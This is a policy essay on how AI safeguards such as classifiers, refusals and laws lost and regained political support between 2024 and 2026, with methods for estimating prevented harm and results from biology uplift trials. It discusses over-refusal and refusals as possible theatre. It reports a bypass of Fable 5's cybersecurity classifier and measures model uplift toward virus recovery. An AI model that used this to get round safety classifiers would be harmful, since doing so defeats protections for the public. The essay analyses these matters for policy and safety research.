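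Blame matters because it often doesn't depend on whether a safeguard works. Suppose the shoe rule would stop one shoe bomb in ten. An official who ended it could expect blame for every later shoe bomb, including the nine in ten it would have missed. Keeping the rule would then protect her from blame ten times as well as it protected passengers from bombs. An article excerpted in Schneier's blog entries tagged "security theater" similarly argues that theatre can be rational for decision-makers. Noem's announcement suggests that officials can relax a rule without seeming careless if they credit new equipment.

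Users who can leave put pressure on whoever runs a safeguard, but air travellers have few alternatives. They can drive 300 miles instead of flying, but they can't drive across an ocean, and no airline can attract customers by offering flights without screening.

Who bears the burden also matters. Each passenger loses only a few minutes in a queue, and the official who imposes the wait loses almost nothing, whereas a company that annoys its customers loses money itself.

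| Safeguard | Vivid disaster | Who gets blamed | Can users avoid it? | Who bears the cost | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe removal | Attempted bombing, 2001 | Officials who relax it, if an attack follows | Only by not flying | Passengers, a little each | Lasted about 19 years |
| Drug approval | Thalidomide | Regulators who approve a bad drug | Rarely | Patients, often unknowingly | Stayed strict until patients organised |
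| Whooping cough vaccine, Britain, 1970s | Fading memory | Doctors and officials, for side effects | Yes, by declining | Children with side effects | Coverage fell from about 80% to 30% |
| Fable 5's biology classifier | None yet | Anthropic, for blocks now and for any attack later | Yes, by switching models | Blocked researchers, and Anthropic in lost sales | Loosened within about three months |

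Four cases are too few to show which condition matters most, especially because the conditions tend to occur together. The last row is also a weak example of lost support, because Anthropic both improved the classifier and narrowed its safety margin.

If the conditions are roughly right, safeguards that AI companies adopt voluntarily are more fragile than those required by law. There has been no AI-assisted catastrophe for people to remember, customers can switch models in minutes, and developers lose sales when safeguards inconvenience customers. If the law required a safeguard, competitors couldn't win customers by dropping it, and the official in charge would have little to gain from relaxing it.

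A serious attack could quickly change all this, and not necessarily for the better. Politicians might demand that every model refuse whatever the attacker had asked about, even if the next attacker was likely to ask about something else. Anthropic took a small step in this direction when it blocked the bypass that Amazon's researchers had found, although its own tests suggested that the bypass did little harm. Anthropic had a better reason for this, keeping a buffer against worse bypasses, than anyone had for the soldiers' empty guns, but an outsider would find it hard to tell the two kinds of measure apart.

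### Are AI refusals theatre?

Critics can make a serious case that many refusals are security theater. Someone who gets a refusal can download an open-weight model and ask it the same question. If the answer is just as good, the refusal has wasted an honest user's time and delayed a dishonest one by half an hour. The developer still benefits, because it looks responsible and can tell a court that its own model refused, so it might keep a refusal that prevents no harm. Schneier noticed the same incentive in hospitals, where baby tags could help defend against a lawsuit even if they did little to stop kidnappers.

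One reply is that extra expense and effort stop some attackers. Many attackers are impulsive, lazy or not very competent, and running a large model without help takes money and some skill. Those who stay with a guarded service also risk being banned or reported to the police. A safeguard can be worth having even if it wouldn't stop a well-funded group.

In their research on airline bombs, Stewart and Mueller assume that a terrorist organisation's bomb would fail 35% of the time and a lone attacker's 80% of the time. Given the other obstacles he faces, the lone attacker would succeed in about 2% of attempts. If an AI system taught him to build a bomb as reliably as an organisation does, his success rate would rise to about 7%. Denying him this help would prevent a lot of harm, unless an open-weight model could teach him nearly as well.

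The break-even formula shows how much depends on that last condition. To use invented numbers, suppose a biology classifier costs honest users $200 million a year in lost work, and an attack would do $1 trillion of damage. If the classifier stops 10% of attacks, it is worthwhile as long as there would otherwise be at least one every 500 years. If it stops only 0.1%, because attackers can use good open-weight models instead, there would have to be at least one every five years. So two people could agree on the cost of the classifier and the damage from an attack but reach opposite conclusions, because they disagree about how useful open-weight models are to attackers.

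Researchers could test this directly by giving one group of novices the best open-weight model and another group a stronger model without its safeguards, then asking both to complete harmless tasks that require the same skills as a dangerous one. If the second group did no better, refusing to help with the dangerous task would add little protection. If it did much better, refusing would deny attackers help they couldn't easily get elsewhere. Researchers would need to update the result whenever a better open-weight model came out.

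Developers could also look at what blocked people do next. If banned scam networks usually returned to full strength within a week using another tool, the bans would be doing little, but if many shrank or disappeared, the effort of switching tools would be stopping some scammers. A full estimate of the harm prevented would have to subtract the harm that had moved elsewhere. Covert tests would be more informative if some testers had only the skills and patience of a typical scammer, since experts who know the system will nearly always find a way through.

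Changing a safeguard in stages would also help. Blalock and colleagues could measure the effect of baggage screening only because airports had started it at different times. The US government ended the shoe rule at every airport at once, which left no way to compare queues and test results at airports with and without it. A developer could relax a classifier for minor fraud in a few countries first and see whether reported scams increased there. This wouldn't work for biological weapons, where attacks are too rare to compare and a mistake could do too much harm, so the evidence would have to come mostly from experiments with harmless tasks.

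## How political support for AI safeguards fell and returned, 2024 to 2026

Between 2024 and 2026, governments and AI companies changed course on safeguards several times, and they usually published their reasons. If safeguards were losing support because their benefits were hidden, the people who weakened them should have complained about the burdens and pointed out that nothing terrible had happened, and support should have returned once harm became visible. Published reasons aren't always the real ones, but they show which arguments officials expected others to accept.

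### California vetoes a safety bill

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that aimed to prevent AI catastrophes. *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) reports that the bill would have made companies safety-test models that cost more than $100 million to train. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), developers would also have had to send their safety plans to the state attorney general and be able to switch their models off. The attorney general could have held them liable for harm.

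A few large developers could estimate what the bill would cost them, but nobody could have named a person it would save. The technology industry lobbied hard against it.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly that the bill singled out models by their size and cost instead of the danger they posed. He thought smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give people "a false sense of security" while imposing strict standards on even the most basic uses of a large model. He also worried about innovation, and noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

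Newsom explicitly rejected the idea that the lack of a disaster meant there was no danger. "We cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", he wrote, and he disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve. But he also wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science", and contrasted SB 1047 with the more than a dozen bills he had just signed against "specific, known risks". It is much easier to meet that standard for deepfakes, which people have seen, than for an attack on the power grid that nobody has yet carried out. An official can therefore sincerely believe in an unseen danger and still ask for a kind of evidence that favours visible ones. (Newsom would apparently have accepted expert risk analyses as evidence, so he wasn't asking for casualties.)

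In a California State Senate press release, Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored SB 1047, called the bill's veto an "unnecessary and dangerous gamble" because catastrophic threats might develop quickly. Strictly speaking, the preparedness paradox, in which people mistake a safeguard's success for a lack of danger, can't explain the veto, because SB 1047 had never been in force.

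### A new president and a new tone

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of risky AI systems to give the government their safety test results before release, according to *On day one, Trump rescinds Biden executive order on AI* (2025). President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day in office, as *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration’s AI EO* (2025) records.

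Three days later Trump signed a second order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). It directed agencies to review everything they had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind anything that hindered American "global AI dominance". It also called for AI systems free from "ideological bias". The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America’s AI Leadership* (2025) called Biden's requirements "onerous and unnecessary" and said they stifled private innovation.

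"Unnecessary" suggests that the danger was small, but neither document argued this or mentioned a lack of incidents. Commentators did argue that the danger was small. For example, *White House Orders Muscular AI Policy*, from DeepLearning.AI, described Biden's order as a guard against "hypothetical, rather than actual, AI risks".

The election explains the timing of the order's revocation better than anything people had learned from fifteen months without visible harm. Trump had promised to revoke the order before he took office, and a president from Biden's party would probably have kept it. The order also required a few developers to report to the government, a burden most chatbot users would never have noticed.

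In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance took the same message to the AI Action Summit in Paris. "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety", he told the audience (Nover, 2025, *JD Vance preaches innovation above all*). He wanted to talk about "AI opportunity". According to the Washington Times (2025), he predicted that the AI future would be won by building power plants and chip factories, not by "hand-wringing about safety". *Vance rails against ‘excessive’ regulation at Paris AI summit* (Adamson and Madhani, 2025) describes the speech as a rebuke to Europe.

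Vance did say that not all safety concerns "go out the window", which Hodges (2025) notes with approval in *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*. The tone also changed outside the United States. The University of Arizona's *Vice President Vance Attends AI Action Summit* (2025) lists innovation and investment among the French hosts' central themes. More than 60 countries signed a joint statement that the United States did not sign, according to the Associated Press (2025), so governments that disagreed about regulation had still agreed to give economic opportunity a much larger place.

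### Europe postpones its high-risk rules

The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024, and its rules for "high-risk" systems were due to apply in August 2026. These rules mostly concern AI that helps make important decisions, such as whom to hire, so they cover more than deliberate misuse. In June 2026, EU lawmakers postponed them to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI built into products.

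The trade association DIGITALEUROPE claims in *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026) that it had led calls to simplify the Act since early 2025. Officials gave two main reasons for the delay: the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply weren't ready, and some countries hadn't appointed authorities to enforce the rules. Officials also wanted to make European companies more competitive.

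*Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, reports the European Commission's estimate that all its proposed changes to the AI Act would save up to €429.5 million a year in administrative costs. The Commission also estimated that postponing the high-risk rules would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million. It did no separate impact assessment, which would have been the natural place to estimate how much harm the delay might allow, arguing that the amendments were "technical in nature". Consumer groups, trade unions and civil liberties organisations objected, but they couldn't name anyone the postponed rules would have protected.

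This is about the closest the public record comes to showing the imbalance between visible costs and invisible benefits. Officials published a rough estimate of the savings but no matching estimate of the harm. Yet companies can't comply with standards that don't exist, and even a regulator convinced of the danger might have delayed the rules until the standards were ready. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), who considers the Act too demanding, complains that the changes were "more cosmetic than real" and only gave Brussels more time.

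### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

From 2023, Anthropic had a policy of matching its safeguards to its models' capabilities. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company had committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of danger. Anthropic dropped that commitment on February 24, 2026.

Competition was one reason. Futurism quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, telling TIME that it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". He also doubted that stopping would help anyone. If four developers are all within three months of building the same dangerous capability and the leader stops, the world still gets that capability at most three months later, and the leader loses its customers.

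In its own announcement, Anthropic (2026) also said it was hard to show how dangerous its models were. The models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to show that it was high. Anthropic had supported a long trial in a real laboratory, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such trials finished. The company had hoped that reaching a dangerous threshold would persuade other developers and governments to act too, but its uncertainty made for "a weak external case" in a political climate it described as anti-regulatory.

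Anthropic still believed in the danger, so it hadn't made the common mistake of taking a quiet period as evidence of safety. But it had failed to convince others and faced bearing the burden of a pause alone. Invisible danger can therefore weaken a safeguard even when the people responsible for the safeguard understand the danger well.

User complaints played no obvious part. The company had never carried out such a pause, so pausing had never inconvenienced a customer. The biology classifiers it had built under the old policy stayed in place. The new version replaced hard commitments with public goals, regular risk reports, and outside review of those reports in some cases. thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who followed the company closely thought it had broken its word.

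### Pictures on a public website

Around New Year 2026, people on the social network X used its chatbot, Grok, to remove the clothes from photographs of women and children, and shared the results. Computer Weekly describes a study by the research group AI Forensics, based on 50,000 posts mentioning Grok over eight days. It found that 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire", and 81% of those people appeared to be women. Some of these pictures may not have been abusive, but anyone using X could see that many were, and victims could recognise themselves and name the tool.

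Regulators responded within days. On January 12, Ofcom (2026), Britain's online safety regulator, opened a formal investigation. By then, Malaysia had restricted Grok nationwide, according to Daily Sabah's *UK's Ofcom probes X over Grok's sexualized AI images* (2026). By January 15, X had announced measures to stop the Grok account from creating intimate images of people. RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images* adds that X blocked such requests in places where the images were illegal and limited the account's image tools to paying subscribers. Ofcom welcomed the changes but kept investigating, and Britain's data protection regulator also opened an inquiry, according to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes*.

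The British government also confirmed plans to ban "nudification" tools, though Burton, in *UK steps up action on AI deepfakes as Ofcom probes X*, says it was unclear whether a ban would cover a general-purpose system such as Grok. The EU went further by adding a ban to the same law that postponed its high-risk rules. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), members approved the combined package by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. EUbusiness' *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps comes into force* (2026) reports that the ban took effect on December 2.

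In a single law, Europe postponed protections whose benefits were hard to see and added one against a widely seen harm. EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a page from the EU's diplomatic service, quotes a Cypriot minister who presents both as successes, one for competitiveness and the other for fundamental rights. The two measures also differed in how many people they burdened. The high-risk rules would have affected thousands of ordinary businesses, while few people have a legitimate need for software that makes fake nude images of strangers. Europe might have passed a safeguard with so little burden even if the harm had been harder to see.

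The shooting at Tumbler Ridge in February also led to pressure for stricter safeguards. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account eight months earlier, and families sued because they thought the company should have done more. After a visible tragedy, people find it hard to picture the harm a stricter safeguard could do. If a developer reported every account with violent conversations to the police, and one in 1,000 belonged to someone who would have attacked, officers would visit 999 other people for each attacker, including some novelists and frightened teenagers. Those people can't complain beforehand because nobody yet knows who they are.

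### A danger shown before an attack

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because it thought the model was too good at hacking for general release. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, a timeline from DeepLearning.AI, these partners maintained critical infrastructure and used the model to find and repair weaknesses in their own software. Outside reviewers disagreed about how much of an advance the model was. No catastrophe had occurred, but the partners could watch the model find flaws in software they relied on.

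On June 2 Trump signed an order setting up voluntary cooperation between AI developers and the government before the release of powerful models. Anthropic wrote at the end of June that it had worked with officials on that approach for ten weeks, so the work began in late April, soon after the restricted release. Just over sixteen months before the order, he had revoked a requirement to share safety test results. The new arrangement was voluntary, but it suggests that a demonstration can change officials' minds without an attack.

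### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9. Three days later, it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required a government licence before any foreigner could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check each user's nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

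The government was reacting to a report that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. The law firm Steptoe, citing Axios, writes that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the concern to senior officials. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick feared military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia could use the models.

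Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. It had reviewed a demonstration that found a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without any bypass. More than two weeks of further testing supported this. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, all found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5 had in Amazon's report. Even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 could reproduce the one exploit. If a Chinese model could already find these vulnerabilities, keeping Fable 5 from Chinese intelligence would have denied it very little.

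Officials could reasonably reply that the bypass might lead to something worse. Someone who has found a small gap may be closer to finding a large one, and Fable 5 was the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic considered dangerous. The government could also lift a suspension, as it later did, whereas stolen capabilities couldn't be recovered. That argument would have justified a suspension of a few days better than one of almost three weeks, especially since trying the same prompts on an older model shouldn't take long.

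Accounts differed even on how much warning there had been. RedState's *Trump Administration Slaps Export Controls on Anthropic's Two Newest AI Models* (2026) relays an official's claim, first published by Axios, that the administration had asked Anthropic to delay the release and that Anthropic had refused. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release. Both sources were anonymous, and each had an interest in defending their own side.

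The legal basis was also new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely wasn't an export. Congress was still considering a bill that would let the department regulate remote access. A customer with employees in Canada sued. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the government hadn't published the order. S&P Global (2026) reports that a senior Commerce official later told Congress that no other agencies had reviewed the order and that no such review was required.

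Within two days of the order, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had signed a letter asking the government to lift it, arguing that it took the best models away from defenders when no real risk justified it. The signers could see exactly what they had lost. Members of Congress also questioned the order. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) calls it a significant new use of export powers with consequences for the wider industry. But Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, agreed with the administration and called the models' reach into government and financial systems "very concerning".

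In the same week, users were complaining that Fable 5's safeguards blocked too much, and Anthropic's statement cited those complaints as evidence that the safeguards were strong. The same classifier can seem both too weak and too strict. Suppose it stops 99.9% of attempts to get around it. Testers who try 10,000 different approaches will find about ten that work, and any one of those can alarm a minister. The same classifier may also block 10,000 harmless requests from programmers and biologists, who will reasonably find it too strict. Neither the testers nor the blocked users can see how many attackers tried and gave up.

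The government relaxed the order in stages, letting selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and withdrawing the controls altogether on June 30. According to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick based the withdrawal on a new evaluation of the risk that the models would reach the wrong hands. Fable 5 returned on July 1 with the stricter classifier, which blocked the bypass but also interrupted routine programming more often. Anthropic reports that government researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong, so the extra blocks may have done more to end the dispute than to prevent harm.

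Part of the problem was that there was no agreed way to judge how serious a bypass was. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each one on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could discover it. On Anthropic's evidence, the June bypass would have scored very low on what it added to existing tools. With a shared scale, officials and the company could have argued about something more specific than whether the model was safe.

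Besides safety concerns, an earlier dispute may have made officials quicker to act against Anthropic. In February the Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. But the government also asked OpenAI to limit the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a few trusted partners, so hostility to Anthropic can't be the only explanation.

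### State laws, the accord and the autumn attacks

Some support had returned before any of these events. In September 2025, a year after his veto, Newsom signed SB 53, a lighter law that requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. By February 2026, Anthropic could cite SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as evidence that governments were starting to adopt its approach. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the law takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report critical safety incidents. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

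SB 53's lighter requirements explain California's change of course better than visible harm does, since Newsom signed the bill months before the Grok scandal and the release of Mythos Preview. A large developer that already publishes a safety framework gives up little when a law requires one, whereas SB 1047 would have exposed it to lawsuits and required a way to shut its models down.

The federal government followed on September 29, 2026, when AI companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that six of them, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. The Trump administration had begun by removing requirements and was now setting deadlines for new ones, though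 it hadn't made them law.

Cyberattacks by people using AI agents also rose that autumn. In CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reports "a marked rise" since September. But that report came out in late November, almost two months after the accord, and so can't have caused it. Supporters of stricter classifiers can cite the damage from these attacks, but opponents can reply that many attackers used cheap open models or bought illicit access to commercial ones. The agency also thought ordinary security precautions would have stopped nearly all the attacks it had seen.

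### What the public wanted

The sponsors of SB 1047 said the public supported the bill. One of them, Economic Security California Action, titled its response *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024). The group was not neutral, but independent surveys also suggest that the public favored regulating AI. In August 2024, a month before the veto, a Pew Research Center survey found that 58% of American adults worried more about too little government regulation of AI, while about 21% worried more about too much. In the spring of 2025, after the revocation and the Paris summit, Gallup found that 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development.

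The two surveys used different questions, so they can't show whether opinion was rising or falling. Neither suggests that the public had stopped believing in the danger, yet federal policy moved towards fewer rules. Surveys like these also measure opinion about rules in general, whose effects most people have never felt.

### Several causes at once

| Turn | What people could see | Who saw it | Effect on safeguards |
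|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 veto, 2024 | Testing, liability | Large developers | Blocked |
| Biden order revoked, 2025 | Reporting to government | Large developers | Weakened |
| EU high-risk rules, 2026 | Paperwork, missing standards | Businesses | Postponed |
| Pause pledge, 2026 | Competitors' progress | Anthropic | Dropped |
| Grok images, 2026 | Sexualised pictures | Victims and the public | Tightened |
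| Mythos Preview, 2026 | Hacking ability in tests | Anthropic, partners, officials | Restricted release |
| Fable 5 bypass, 2026 | One demonstration | Amazon, officials | Suspension, then tighter |
| SB 53, 2025 | No single harm | Legislators | New law |

Every retreat in the table came after the safeguards had shown visible drawbacks, but these fell mostly on companies and national ambitions. Ordinary users had hardly felt any of the measures. Officials and companies talked about competition, innovation and badly designed rules. None argued that a quiet period had shown the danger to be small, and Newsom and Anthropic explicitly said the opposite. The link in which people wrongly conclude from a lack of harm that the danger is small therefore has the least support here, though officials may have believed this without saying so.

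There is better evidence that visible harm restores support. Regulators acted on Grok within days, and visible harm explains that speed better than anything else does. The federal change of course in 2026 is harder to attribute to visible harm because it has several possible explanations. Models became much better at hacking, officials worried about China and Russia, Anthropic quarrelled with the Pentagon, and companies that expected regulation had reason to help write it. Any one of these could have changed policy on its own.

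The sequence best fits a narrower version of the explanation, in which competition and industry pressure gave politicians and developers reasons to weaken safeguards, and the lack of visible victims made it easy to do so. Newsom could veto SB 1047 without facing anyone it would have saved, whereas a politician who defended Grok's image tool after January 2026 would have had to face women whose pictures were already online.

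## How to estimate harm that did not happen

When European officials postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, they estimated how much the delay would save businesses but not how much harm it might allow. They could have tried to estimate both, since epidemiologists and payment companies regularly estimate harm that never happened. The arithmetic is easy, but some of the inputs are little better than guesses.

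### The basic estimate

For a common crime such as fraud, we can estimate a safeguard's benefit like this:

prevented harm = attempts × chance of success × loss per success × share blocked × (1 − share displaced)

Suppose 1,000 people a year try to use a chatbot to commit fraud. With its full help, 10% of them would succeed and steal $20,000 each, or $2 million in all. A safeguard that blocks 80% of these people would prevent $1.6 million of losses if everyone it blocks gives up. It would prevent $800,000 if half of them switch to an equally good tool, and only $160,000 if 90% do.

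An attempt here means a person's whole scheme, including any rewordings of a refused request.

A 10% error in any of the first four inputs changes the answer by 10%. An error in the displacement figure can matter much more when displacement is high. Raising the figure from 50% to 55% cuts the estimate of prevented harm by a tenth, but raising it from 90% to 95% cuts the estimate by half.

The table gives each input an invented range, to show how the uncertainty adds up.

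| Input | Least benefit | Most benefit | Where evidence could come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 500 | 5,000 | Detected misuse, plus a guess about the rest |
| Chance of success | 2% | 20% | Seized scam records, trials |
| Loss per success | $5,000 | $50,000 | Victims' reports |
| Share blocked | 60% | 95% | Covert tests |
| Share displaced | 95% | 50% | Following banned groups to other tools |

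The values in the first column give $1,500 of prevented harm, and those in the second give about $24 million. The errors probably wouldn't all be in the same direction. But even if they were unrelated, and each range had a 90% chance of containing the true value, the top of the final range would be about 100 times the bottom.

Developers know most about the share blocked, because they can pay people to attack their own systems. In this example, knowing that share exactly would hardly narrow the final range, while knowing the share displaced exactly would narrow it from about 100-fold to about 55-fold.

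The formula also omits two effects that can raise the estimate. First, blocked people may switch to a worse tool instead of an equally good one. If half of them switch and are then only 60% as likely to succeed, the safeguard in the first example prevents $1.12 million in harm instead of $0.8 million. Second, some people may never try because they expect a refusal. If there were 200 of them, the safeguard might prevent another $0.4 million in harm that would not appear in any log. Deciding whether the safeguard is worth its friction takes a further comparison, like the break-even calculation for air marshals.

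### Letting some fraud through on purpose

When a company blocks a suspicious payment, nobody learns whether it was honest, which is known as the selective-labels problem. Some payment companies get around this by letting a small random share of suspicious payments through and checking how many turn out to be fraudulent. If a company flags 100,000 payments, releases 1,000 of them at random and later finds that 300 were fraudulent, then about 30,000 of the flagged payments were probably fraudulent. Because of sampling error, the true number could be anywhere from about 27,000 to 33,000.

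In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, Manapat explains how the payments company Stripe used this method. In an example with made-up numbers, a system flags 100,000 of a million payments and releases 5,000 of those. If 4,000 of the 5,000 turn out to be fraudulent, about 80,000 of the 100,000 flagged payments were. Another 10,000 frauds turn up among the payments the system never flagged, so it catches about 80,000 of 90,000 frauds, or 89%, and misses about 11%.

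A better version releases more of the payments near the blocking threshold, where the system is least sure, and almost none of those with the highest scores. Each released payment then represents all similar payments, released or blocked, so one with a 1% chance of release counts as 100. The company learns more for each dollar of fraud it lets through, but one unexpected result among the highest-scoring payments can greatly change the estimate. The company can also use the results to estimate what would happen if it raised the threshold, which matters to merchants whose customers are annoyed by blocked payments.

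Manapat imagines a risk team setting aside $10,000 a month for fraud that it knowingly allows. An AI developer couldn't do this so easily, because the victims of a scam it let through would be strangers who hadn't agreed to the risk. The developer also usually wouldn't learn whether the scam had worked, whereas a risk team learns of fraud because cardholders dispute the charges within weeks or months.

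Letting a random sample of flagged requests through would be unacceptable for biological weapons, and it wouldn't be very informative. If 10 of 100,000 flagged requests came from people building a weapon, a random 1,000 would have about a 10% chance of including one of them. The developer would probably learn only that such people are rare, and might help one of them kill a great many people. Random sampling makes more sense for flagged questions about blood pressure, where it could show how often a classifier blocks patients for no reason.

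Even a good estimate of blocked fraud leaves out displacement, the fraud that moves elsewhere. Stripe's marketing piece *How six enterprises reduced fraud and increased authorization rates* credits the company with blocking $9.5 million in fraudulent charges on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter that "likely would have ended in disputes". Some of the thieves presumably used the same cards elsewhere. The financial technology site WhiteSight reports that card testing, in which criminals make small charges to see which stolen cards still work, has fallen by 80% on Stripe while rising across the industry. Some card testing may have moved to Stripe's competitors, although it might have risen there anyway.

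### Testing how much AI helps people

An uplift trial is a safer way to estimate what a blocked person might have achieved. Researchers give AI to a random half of their volunteers and ask everyone to do harmless tasks that stand in for a dangerous one.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial of this kind in a real laboratory. The 153 volunteers were mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they had 39 four-hour sessions to work alone on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers switched off. The staff who assessed the results didn't know who had used AI.

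Only four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed the three central tasks. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the first rate to the second runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting a novice's chance of success by about three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

The researchers planned the trial expecting success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a real doubling of the odds of success. It is therefore decent evidence against a huge effect, but it could easily have missed a moderate one.

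The less demanding measures mostly favoured AI. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, people with AI were more likely to reach the step than people without it. In the task of keeping human cells alive, 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. When the researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They added this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than their planned comparison.

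To apply this result to the basic estimate, suppose someone makes a serious attempt at a biological attack once every ten years, with a 1% chance of doing $1 trillion of damage. If AI makes success 1.42 times as likely, it adds about $420 million a year in expected damage, and a perfect safeguard could prevent at most that amount. The added damage is about $1.6 billion a year at the top of the plausible range and negative at the bottom, where AI would hinder attackers. An attack also involves much more than these laboratory tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters predicted only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak if a future trial found a fivefold uplift.

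The trial also tested old models on inexperienced users. METR (2026), an evaluation group that helped with the trial, notes that companies launched four new frontier models during the trial. Two-fifths of the volunteers with AI never uploaded a photograph to it, though doing so might have helped them find out what had gone wrong in an experiment. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and the volunteers with AI found the AI less useful as the weeks went by. More practised users might have got more out of the same models.

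AI helps novices far more with biology tasks on a computer than it did with laboratory work. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The models often did better alone than when novices used them. Accuracy on written problems probably overstates the danger from novices, because a person who knows what to do can still contaminate a dish of cells.

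It may be a better guide to the danger from people who already have laboratory skills, and developers have recently focused their tests on them. In a small trial for the April 2026 release of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked biologists with PhDs to write a method for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders looked for 18 errors, any one of which would make the method fail. The twelve people using Mythos Preview made 4.3 of these errors on average, while the ten using the older Opus 4.6 made 6.6. The Mythos Preview group also did significantly better than six people with only the internet, but nobody produced a method that would have worked.

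By June, Anthropic was more worried. It judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", though it still placed the model below its threshold for help with novel weapons. It also placed the next version, Mythos 5.1, below that threshold, but as a precaution treated it as able to help people with basic technical training make known weapons. In one exercise, five teams of biologists and AI specialists used Mythos 5.1 to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Graders couldn't reliably tell which teams included plant disease specialists. Seven of the nine participants who gave an opinion thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

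In November the company ran a similar exercise with Mythos 5.2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the graders' estimate that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the slightly older Opus 5.5. But none of the reports scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 is probably below the threshold, but doubts that this kind of testing would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

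These assessments suggest that current models help people more than the models Hong's volunteers used, especially people with some training. They don't give a number for the formula, because the teams only wrote plans and nobody tried to carry them out. Repeating the laboratory trial with current models would help a great deal, and it would be affordable, since METR says the first trial cost $1.9 million. METR would like to see a new trial every six months.

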